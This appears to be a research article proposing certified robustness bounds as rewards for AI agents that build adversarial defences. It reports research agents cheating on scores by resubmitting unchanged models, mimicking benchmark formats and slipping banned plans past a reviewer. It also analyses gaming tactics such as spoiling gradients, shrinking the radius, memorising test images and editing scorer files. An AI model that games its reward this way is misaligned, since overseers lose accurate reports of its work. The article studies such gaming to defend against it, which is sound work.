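# Certified robustness bounds as a reward for AI agents that build adversarial defences

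## Adversarial attacks, certificates and research agents

Certified robustness is a proof that a machine-learning model will keep its answer on a given input however an attacker alters that input, as long as the alteration stays below a stated size. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which attackers can fool with changes too small for a person to see. It could also be used to score defences built by AI agents, which have begun to design and test machine-learning methods by themselves. The usual score counts how often the defended model withstands a chosen set of attacks. A certified score would count only the inputs for which software has proved that no attack of the allowed kind can succeed.

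### Small changes and wrong answers

An image classifier might sort colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, such as "cat" and "truck". Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

An adversarial example for this classifier is a photograph that an attacker has changed, within allowed limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name and reported such images for every network studied. Random changes rarely produce them. When the researchers added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a digit classifier still got about half right. Changes roughly a sixteenth of that size, found by searching,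 reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an arithmetic explanation of why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who changes every input by a small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the sum, raises it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 96 times the average weight size. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. A single such step changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit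 of an 8-bit image.

Researchers call the "allowed limits" the threat model, meaning the exact set of changes an attacker may make. Most work allows any change that stays within a ball around the original photograph. The ball's radius, called the perturbation radius ε, is the size of the largest allowed change. The images inside the ball depend on how one measures the size of a change.

- In the l-infinity ball, no single value may move by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, every colour value can shift by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, all of them at once if the attacker likes.
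- In the l2 ball, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change: square each of the 3,072 changes, add them up, and take the square root. A radius of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value by half its full range, or all of them by about 2.3/255 each.

The first of those two l2 changes lies outside the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 and the second lies inside it, so a radius means little without its norm. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that work on certified robustness usually assumes an attacker who knows the network's design and every parameter.

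### How an attack and a verifier treat the same ball

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it comes close to the best an attacker can do with gradients alone. PGD starts at the original photograph or at a random point in the ball. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and the gradient shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it does more damage. PGD then moves every value a fixed step α in the damaging direction, pulls back any value that has strayed beyond the radius, and repeats. If δ is the change so far, x the photograph, y its true class, L the loss and P the pulling back, one round is

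δ_new = P( δ + α · sign( ∇L(x + δ, y) ) ).

PGD fools an undefended network quickly. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard network for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and PGD needed three rounds to succeed on the median photograph at ε = 4/255. Defended networks are harder to assess because, although most successful attacks succeed early, some take thousands of rounds. Doldo and colleagues also found that PGD often returns to a point it has already visited and can then only repeat the same steps. An evaluator can stop there without changing PGD's result, but an adversarial example may still exist elsewhere in the ball.

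Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the worst losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient attacks find roughly the worst case on networks trained in the ways they tried. It does not rule out an isolated worse point, as they acknowledge, and it gives little reason to trust a failed attack on a network built to mislead gradients. Evaluators therefore often combine several attacks. AutoAttack, the usual bundle, combines two refined versions of PGD with two other methods. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes accuracy under attack as the main figure that robustness benchmarks use to compare models.

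A verifier works on the whole ball at once. For a photograph of a cat, it considers the margin, meaning the score for "cat" minus the score for a rival class, and looks for the smallest value the margin takes anywhere in the ball:

smallest margin = min over all x′ in the ball of ( score_cat(x′) − score_rival(x′) ).

If the minimum margin of "cat" over each of its nine rivals is above zero, "cat" wins at every point in the ball, including points no attack has tried. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete for common networks, so the time needed can grow very quickly with network size. Many verifiers instead compute a lower bound, a number guaranteed not to exceed the true minimum. If the true minimum is 0.8, a lower bound of 0.3 proves that the photograph is robust. A lower bound of −0.2 doesn't prove anything, so the verifier must return "unknown" even though the photograph is robust. Randomized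 smoothing, interval bounds, Lipschitz bounds and complete verifiers differ in how they obtain their guarantees and how much computation they need.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an input robust when an adversarial example exists within the radius, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Neither property implies the other. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attack becomes a complete method if it answers "robust" whenever it finds nothing. It then recognises every robust input, but also declares many non-robust inputs robust. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Soundness matters more for a reward, because an unsound verifier can issue a false certificate and an agent could be rewarded for it. Some methods guarantee soundness only with high probability, such as 99.9%.

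*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built to be certifiable, stresses that a certificate proves a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" would earn a certificate on all of them. Researchers therefore report the share of photographs that are both certified and correctly classified, which for this classifier would be about 10% on a balanced test set with ten classes.

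### Three accuracies

As an invented example, suppose we run a PGD attack and a sound verifier on the same 1,000 test photographs with the same threat model, l-infinity at 8/255. The classifier labels 900 of the unperturbed photographs correctly. PGD finds adversarial examples for 300 of those, so 600 survive and the attacked accuracy is 60%. The verifier proves 450 robust, so the certified accuracy is 45%. That leaves 150 photographs that neither tool has settled. Suppose also that 70 of them are robust and 80 are not.

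| Photographs | Number | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with proof | 450 | counts | counts | counts |
| Robust, without proof | 70 | – | counts | counts |
| Not robust, but PGD missed the adversarial example | 80 | – | – | counts |
| Not robust, and PGD found an adversarial example | 300 | – | – | – |
| Wrong before any attack | 100 | – | – | – |
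| **Total** | 1,000 | 45% | 52% | 60% |

In general:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

The left-hand inequality depends on soundness, since a sound verifier certifies only photographs that are robust. The right-hand one holds because no attack can succeed where no adversarial example exists. A stronger attack would lower the 60% towards 52%, and a tighter verifier would raise the 45% towards it. In practice an evaluator sees only the 45% and the 60%, because nobody knows the 52%, and a low certified figure may come from a fragile network or a loose verifier.

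### An agent that works for a score

A research agent is an AI system that designs, codes and tests machine-learning methods by itself. The simplest way to direct one is with an outcome reward, where a program called the scorer computes a number from whatever the agent submits. The agent is free to choose how it produces the submission. Outcome rewards suit defence building because the feedback is automatic. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes HARD, a system that already revises the defences around language-model agents in response to attacks that succeeded.

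The most detailed evidence on how agents behave under such a score comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Two of the ten are closely related to adversarial examples: jailbreaks, where an attacker rewords a harmful request until the model complies, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The agents were told to raise this score, but it was not used to train them.

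The scorer ran three to five public benchmarks per failure. It measured how much the new model had closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one on each benchmark. For example, a model that went from refusing 40% of disguised harmful requests to refusing 70% would have closed half the gap. The scorer then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. A separate check rejected models that had become significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The agents never saw the test items, and another copy of Claude read their code for forbidden shortcuts before anything ran.

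On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark unknown to them, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

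Outright cheating was rare, with a monitor flagging 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Chen, Wen and Kirchner break these down in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. However, the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to evade it, which an agent that cared more about the score might do.

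The runs in which no agent broke a rule are more troubling for reward design. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, and the negative result is worse than no training at all. Jailbreak scores had a different weakness, because a model can raise them by refusing everything. Among methods scored only on the HarmBench benchmark, those that failed a check for excessive refusal had closed 80.1% of the gap, against 28.6% for those that passed. In the most extreme case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the scorer would have ranked the least helpful models first. Chen and colleagues had expected this and added the check in advance.

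A jailbreak benchmark of this kind in effect measures attacked accuracy, which here is the share of harmful requests a model still refuses after a particular set of attacks. The study's safeguards against gaming this score seem to have worked, but each one targets a method that someone had anticipated.

Suppose such an agent is asked to defend the photograph classifier. If it is rewarded for attacked accuracy, it can raise the 60% by making the network robust on more photographs. It can get the same reward by only making PGD fail on some of the 300 photographs where PGD used to succeed, for instance by spoiling the gradients that PGD follows. Rewarding certified accuracy instead prevents the agent from gaining reward this way, as long as the verifier is sound. But certified accuracy doesn't count the 70 photographs that are robust without proof, and the agent may get a higher reward for a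 network that is easy to verify than for one that is hard to fool.

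## Why attack scores can be gamed and sound lower bounds resist it

Human researchers have often built defences that spoil gradients, sometimes on purpose and sometimes without noticing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can leave an attack without a usable gradient.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The usual causes are operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding, and numerical errors.
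- Stochastic gradients come from randomness while the model runs. If a defence resizes every photograph at random before classifying it, the gradient for one size may be of little use against the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Some defences clean up a photograph by passing it repeatedly through a second network. On the way back through all those steps, the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows until it is useless.

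A defence with any of these properties is an obfuscated defence if adversarial examples remain while the attacks fail.

### A defence that rounds its input

Suppose a linear classifier of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues analysed has a margin of 50m between "cat" and its closest rival on a particular photograph, where m is the average size of the weights that make up the margin. By their arithmetic, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 in the damaging direction lowers the margin by about 96m, so the photograph is not robust, and PGD finds the attack easily.

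Now suppose an agent adds a line of code that rounds every value to the nearest of 16 levels before it reaches the classifier. In brightness steps from 0 to 255, the levels are 0, 17, 34 and so on. A value of 105 becomes 102, and so do 104 and 106. Since a tiny change to the value leaves the output exactly as it was, the derivative is zero. (At the jumps between levels it does not exist, but PGD almost never lands on one.) PGD's update then reads

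δ_new = P( δ + α · sign(0) ) = δ,

so PGD stays at its starting point however long the evaluator runs it. Random starting points hardly help, because random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift this margin by only about 2m. The scorer records that the photograph survived.

Rounding does not remove the adversarial examples. The limit of 8 steps lets the attacker raise 105 to 113, which rounds to 119 instead of 102, a jump of 17. Raising 100 to 108 has no effect, because both round to 102. If the brightness values are spread evenly between the levels, 8 out of every 17 can jump in the direction the attacker wants. The average change per value is then 8/17 × 17/255 = 8/255, the same as without rounding. The attacker can therefore still lower the margin by about 96m, so "cat" still loses.

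Athalye and colleagues found such examples with a small change to PGD called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the real defence, rounding included, to get the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding left every value unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but points in a useful direction. For randomized defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The table gives one defence of each kind, all tested with an l-infinity limit of about 8/255.

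| Defence | Gradient problem | Accuracy under its designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (a form of rounding) with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans up the photograph first | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding is the most instructive of these for reward design. Without the encoding, adversarial training (training a network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly) gave about 50% accuracy under attack. Adding the encoding raised the score to 80% under the designers' own attack, so an agent rewarded for that score would have kept the encoding, even though it seems to have made the network less robust.

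### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The two that held up both used adversarial training.

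The researchers also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. For example, a one-step attack may do better than a many-step one, or random search may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A scorer could check for these signs automatically. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that some obfuscated defences don't show them, so passing the checks proves little. An agent that knew the checks could also optimize against them.

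Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. This helped less than hoped. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. Most gave no measurable protection. One, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to spoil gradients. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the photograph can switch a different set of units on.

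Defences for language models have a similar history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They bypassed most of them with success rates above 90%, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. The rates differed because many designers had reused a fixed list of known attack prompts or run a generic attack with little computing power, while Nasr and colleagues tuned each attack to the defence and gave it a large budget. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt, fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while a tuned search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

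Some defences have held up against strong attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates tailored prompt injections, raised the attack success rate against one filter from zero to 28%, but the rate stayed very low against at least one defence that restricts what the agent's software may do. For image classifiers, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) identifies adversarial training as the method that has remained robust in practice, although it scales poorly and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

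### Agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own attack. AI agents have since made that conclusion doubtful. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives an agent a defence's description and code, and the agent must produce adversarial images that defeat it. Scoring only requires running the defended classifier on those images. The benchmark contains 51 defences taken from real research code and 24 tidied versions written for a self-study course.

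In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an ensemble of their strongest agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. These appear to be the latest published scores. Today's models are considerably stronger and would probably break more of both.

*Claudini* (2026) has agents invent the attack algorithms. The agents started from more than 30 published attacks on language models, then repeatedly wrote a new variant, tested it with a fixed amount of computing and read the result. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing methods. One variant still succeeded in 100% of attempts against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier automated method reached 82%. The agents had developed this variant on other models and a different task.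 *Claudini* proposes such automated attack research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

It seems a good standard for evaluation. For reward design, the question is whether a scorer could simply use such an attacker and reward the defending agent for whatever survives the attack.

### More attacks still give an upper bound

Each attack the scorer adds lowers attacked accuracy or leaves it unchanged, but the score remains an upper bound on true robust accuracy however many attacks the scorer runs. The scorer cannot determine from the results how large the remaining gap is.

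Checking every image in the ball would close the gap, but there are too many. If each of the 3,072 values can take 17 brightness levels (its own, and up to 8 steps either way), the ball around one photograph contains 17^3,072 images, or about 10^3,780. Sampling doesn't help much either, because an attacker needs only one adversarial example. If 100,000 random images from the ball all get the right answer, we can be 95% confident that adversarial examples make up less than about 0.003% of the ball, but that could still be more than 10^3,775 images.

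This matters more when an agent optimizes the score than when a researcher reports it once. In the invented example of 1,000 photographs, attacked accuracy was 60% and true robust accuracy was 52%. A rounding step like the one above could raise attacked accuracy to almost 90%, the classifier's accuracy before any attack, while leaving true robust accuracy close to 52%. An agent that tries hundreds of designs and keeps the highest scorer will tend to find designs like this if they are easier to find than robust ones. A better attacker makes them harder to find, but the agent is still rewarded for every adversarial example the attacker misses.

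Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to demonstrate only one successful attack, while a defender "must show no attack can succeed".

### A reward that cannot exceed true robust accuracy

The certified reward asks the defender to do this, one photograph at a time. Suppose the scorer holds N photographs x_1, …, x_N with correct labels y_1, …, y_N, which the agent has not seen. For a submitted classifier f and a radius ε, the reward is

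R(f) = (1/N) · Σ C_i,

where C_i is 1 if f(x_i) = y_i and the verifier proves f robust on x_i at radius ε, and 0 otherwise. A verdict of "unknown" therefore earns nothing. True robust accuracy on the same photographs is

T(f) = (1/N) · Σ T_i,

where T_i is 1 if f(x′) = y_i for every x′ in the ball of radius ε around x_i, and 0 otherwise.

If the verifier is sound, R(f) ≤ T(f). The proof takes one photograph at a time:

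1. Suppose C_i = 1. Then f(x_i) = y_i, and the verifier has declared f robust on x_i.
2. Because the verifier is sound, f(x′) = f(x_i) for every x′ in the ball.
3. So f(x′) = y_i for every x′ in the ball, which means T_i = 1.
4. If instead C_i = 0, then C_i ≤ T_i whatever T_i is.

Every C_i is therefore at most T_i, and so the average of the C_i is at most the average of the T_i.

The proof holds however f was built, whether the agent trained it normally, copied it from a published paper or designed it specifically to defeat PGD. If the reward is 45%, at least 45% of those photographs are robust.

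A verifier can check the rounding classifier without using a gradient. For each colour value, it can list the levels that an 8-step change could reach, of which there are at most two, and take the more damaging one. Adding up the 3,072 worst cases gives the exact smallest margin in the ball, about 50m − 96m = −46m. Because this margin is negative, the photograph gets no certificate, and the agent gets no reward for the rounding step.

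An attack score counts a photograph when a search for adversarial examples fails, so making the network hard to analyse can raise the score. That tactic loses reward under a certified score, which counts a photograph only when a proof succeeds. Larger networks are harder to analyse, and a verifier may return "unknown" for a network with many jumps or very long computations.

### What the guarantee depends on

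The inequality is only useful as a reward under three conditions, and an agent may have an incentive to weaken each of them.

The scorer has to be sound. If it issues false certificates for a share F of the test photographs, the guarantee weakens to R(f) ≤ T(f) + F, and an agent can earn more reward by increasing F. Rounding errors and software bugs can produce false certificates.

The scored model also has to be the deployed one. A certificate applies to one exact function from pixels to answers. If an engineer later stores the weights at lower precision, or resizes photographs before they reach the network, the proof no longer covers the deployed function. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) met a version of this problem in spacecraft control. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, they used language models to design controllers with proofs of performance that relied on a particular way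 of dividing continuous motion into one-second steps. When they divided the motion differently, the ranking of their best controllers for pursuing a moving target changed.

Finally, the threat model has to include the attacks that matter. A certificate for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 guarantees nothing against an attacker who rotates the photograph or covers part of it with a sticker. The agent has no reason to protect against changes that the score doesn't cover.

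### What a sound verifier still lets through

Even when every certificate is true, the reward can be high for a poor defence if the agent controls what the certificates are about.

The radius is the simplest case. At ε = 0, the ball contains only the original photograph, so certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, which was 90% in the invented example. An agent that could choose ε would choose a tiny value. It might also shrink the radius without changing ε. Many image networks begin by rescaling their input, such as by dividing every value by 0.25. If the scorer measures ε = 8/255 after that step, the attacker's limit on the original image is only 2/255, and a larger rescaling factor would shrink it further. Jain and colleagues avoided a similar problem when scoring spacecraft attitude controllers. They scored the angle from which the spacecraft provably recovers, because an agent could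 have inflated the more obvious measure, the level of a mathematical function, by multiplying the controller's settings. Rewarding the average certified radius removes the need to pick one ε, but the radius must still be measured on a fixed scale.

An agent has similar freedom in choosing the norm. The l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains changes with l2 length up to 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An l2 certificate at radius 0.5 leaves most of those changes uncovered, but the agent could still report it as "certified robustness".

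An agent that could choose the test photographs would pick easy ones. If it only knew them, it could score even higher by storing each photograph with its label and building a classifier that returns that label for any image within 8/255 of the photograph. If photographs with different labels are always more than 16/255 apart, no image is within 8/255 of two of them, so the classifier is correct and robust on the entire test set. A verifier able to handle the lookup would correctly certify 100% of the test set, even though the classifier would be useless on new photographs.

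#### Repeated submissions

Scores can still reveal information about hidden test photographs. If a network's long-run certified accuracy is 45%, its score on 1,000 photographs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone. An agent that submits 150 equally good networks and reports the best score could expect to exceed that long-run accuracy by about 4 points if the networks' errors were independent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because networks from the same agent tend to succeed on the same photographs. But an agent that uses each score to decide what to try next can fit the test set more closely than one that submits at random.

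A verifier with no randomness would give the same network the same score every time, so agents would gain nothing by resubmitting an unchanged model, as some did in the study by Chen and colleagues. But an agent could retrain the network from a new random start and try again. *Claudini* reports an example of the more general problem, in which an automated search tuned the settings of 25 existing attacks. Results on the tuning targets kept improving while results on unseen targets stalled.

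The inequality R(f) ≤ T(f) survives all this, since it concerns only the photographs in the test set. What suffers is the inference to other photographs. A second, sealed test set that the scorer uses once, for the final reward, restores it. If its N photographs are random draws from the population of interest, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound on certified accuracy in that population:

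R(f) − √( ln(1/0.05) / (2N) ).

For N = 10,000, the deduction is 1.2 percentage points. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents improve training data, similarly separates the two roles. Agents get feedback on the target task during the search, and hidden data measure how well the selected model generalizes.

#### The constant classifier

The classifier that labels every photograph "cat" has C_i = 1 only on photographs of cats. With ten balanced classes, its reward is therefore 10% at every radius.

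At ε = 8/255, a constant classifier scores only 10%, compared with 45% in the invented example. It becomes more attractive if the test set is unbalanced or the radius is large. If 90% of the inputs to a content filter are harmless, a filter that always answers "harmless" scores 90%. At ε = 0.5 in the l-infinity norm, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same uniform mid-grey image. The classifier gives that image a single label, so it can be robustly correct only on photographs whose true label is the same. True robust accuracy is then at most 10% for every possible classifier, so none can beat the constant one.

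Partly constant classifiers are a more realistic worry. Suppose a network earns certificates on 30% of cats and 30% of dogs. If each class is a tenth of the test set, together they contribute 6 percentage points to the reward. A network that never predicts "cat" no longer has to tell the two apart, so it might earn certificates on 70% of dogs, which contributes 7 points. The reward rises even though the classifier can't recognize cats. Jailbreak scores rose in a similar way when a model refused everything, and a similar remedy is to require a minimum accuracy for each class.

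### What the scorer must fix in advance

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) distinguishes general reward hacks, such as editing the grader, from task-specific ones, which exploit how one particular task measures progress. Spoiling gradients to defeat PGD fits the task-specific description, and so do most of the loopholes above. The same work lists a task in which the agent's own software reports the speed that determines its score. A certified scorer should not accept any number from the agent, and should settle the following before the agent starts:

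- The norm, ε and the scale for measuring them, which should be the raw pixel values.
- The test photographs and their labels, hidden from the agent, with a separate sealed set for the final reward.
- The verifier, including its version, settings, numerical precision and time limit per photograph. A timeout counts as "unknown".
- The form of a submission. The scorer should take one file containing the entire deployed model, with any rescaling or rounding of the input, and refuse operations that the verifier cannot handle soundly.
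- The number of submissions and how much of the score the agent sees after each.
- The minimum ordinary accuracy, overall and for each class.

The last item needs care because agents can aim for a threshold. In another task that *Aligning Autoresearch* describes, the reward stops rising once a language model is good enough, and an agent can exploit this by cutting training short so that the model only just qualifies. An agent with a certified reward would likewise let ordinary accuracy fall to the minimum whenever that yields more certificates. The minimum should therefore be a level that the deployer would accept.

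*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives a reason to expect that some loophole will remain: automated research combines many possible actions with an imprecise goal and broad permissions. The list makes the goal more precise and removes some of the actions, but it doesn't stop an agent with access to the scorer's files from changing them.

### Precedents

No published work appears to have rewarded research agents for certified robustness, so the proposal is untested. The closest precedent for training is reinforcement learning on machine-checked proofs. AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to prove competition mathematics problems this way, with the proof checker Lean verifying their proofs. This is encouraging, but a mathematical prover normally receives a fixed theorem. An agent that builds defences also builds the network that the theorem is about, so it can make its task easier by choosing a network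 whose robustness is simpler to prove.

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) is closer in this respect. Its agents must make a program faster and supply a machine-checked proof that the new version behaves exactly like the old one. The motive is the same as for certified robustness, since agents rewarded for passing tests learn to pass them whether or not the program is correct. The main drawback is also the same. A program may be correct and fast, yet too hard for the agent to prove correct within its budget. The agent must then decide whether to keep working on the proof or look for a program that is easier to verify.

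*Proof-Carrying Evolution* comes closest to using a certified bound as a reward. In its docking task, a language model proposed numbers for a spacecraft controller and its certificate, and a program checked the certificate in exact arithmetic. The score was the proved upper limit on the number of one-second steps needed to dock. Over 20 runs each, the two best language models reached median limits of 38 and 38.5, against 52 for the best standard classical method. A classical optimizer that chose its certificates for the same objective reached 40, so much of the advantage seems to have come from better certificates. The scores were used only to select among proposals, not to train the models.

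Jain and colleagues also tested whether verification can be left until the end. They ran a conventional search, without a language model, that ranked docking controllers by simulated cost. Every run produced new certified designs when the search reserved places for certified candidates, but none did without this rule. They then tried to certify the 9,399 controllers that the unverified search had produced, and succeeded with 2. Neural networks may behave differently, but the result suggests that if a search ranks defences by attack score, certifying the winner afterwards could fail even if the winner is robust.

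## Randomized smoothing as the scorer

A certified reward needs a verifier that works on any network the agent submits. Randomized smoothing comes closest because it doesn't use the network's internals. It builds a second classifier g from the submitted classifier f, and the certificate applies to g.

### The smoothed classifier

To classify a photograph x, g adds random noise to it many times and returns the class that f gives most often. The noise is Gaussian, so each of the 3,072 colour values gets its own random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Formally,

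g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + noise) = c ).

With σ = 0.5 and values that run from 0 to 1, a typical noise vector has an l2 length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28. An attacker limited to an l2 length of 1 can shift the noisy copies only slightly, so the proportions of f's outputs on them should stay roughly the same.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than R in the l2 norm, where

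R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The radius grows with the noise level and with the top class's lead over the other classes.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, "cat" and "dog". Then p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

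1. An attacker moves the photograph by δ, so the noisy copies now centre on x + δ. All we know about f is that it answered "cat" on a share p_A of the copies around x.
2. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, we look for the one that loses the most "cat" answers when the cloud moves. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, this classifier puts its "dog" answers where the move raises the density of copies most in proportion, which is far out in the direction of δ. It therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
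3. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. After the move, the probability of "cat" is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ), where ‖δ‖ is the l2 length of δ.
4. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier that fits the fact does at least as well.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attack of length 1.0 leaves "cat" with at least 63% of the answers. An attack of length 1.3 could reduce that share to 39%, and g would then answer "dog".

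We cannot guarantee a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because the worst-case classifier in step 2 exists. But a particular f may be much more robust than the formula indicates, so smoothing is not a complete method. Cohen and colleagues constructed classifiers for which g gives the same answer everywhere, while the formula returns a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

### From samples to a certificate

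Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the scorer has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm takes four steps.

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent answer as the guess for the top class.
2. Draw a much larger number n of fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often f gives that class. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate, since the class won partly by doing well in that batch.
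3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α. The usual α is 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, which for the scorer means "unknown".

In the notation of the certified reward, C_i is 1 if the returned class is correct and R exceeds ε.

Suppose f answers "cat" on about 99,100 of 100,000 copies. The lower bound is then 0.99, and with σ = 0.5 the scorer can certify a radius of 1.16. Now suppose all 100,000 answers are "cat". The data are still compatible with a p_A slightly below 1, and the best lower bound is α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. The radius is then about 3.8σ, and no classifier can get more from this number of samples, even one that always answers "cat". The cap rises slowly with n:

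| Samples per photograph | Largest possible radius (α = 0.001) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Step 4 treats all the other classes as a single rival by setting p_B to 1 − p_A. This is simple and usually reduces the certified radius only slightly, because most of the remaining answers tend to go to one runner-up. The reduction is larger when those answers are spread over several classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with both probabilities can certify a photograph even when p_A is below one half. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, it gives a radius of 0.36σ, where the standard algorithm abstains. To use this formula, the scorer would need bounds on p_A and p_B that hold jointly.

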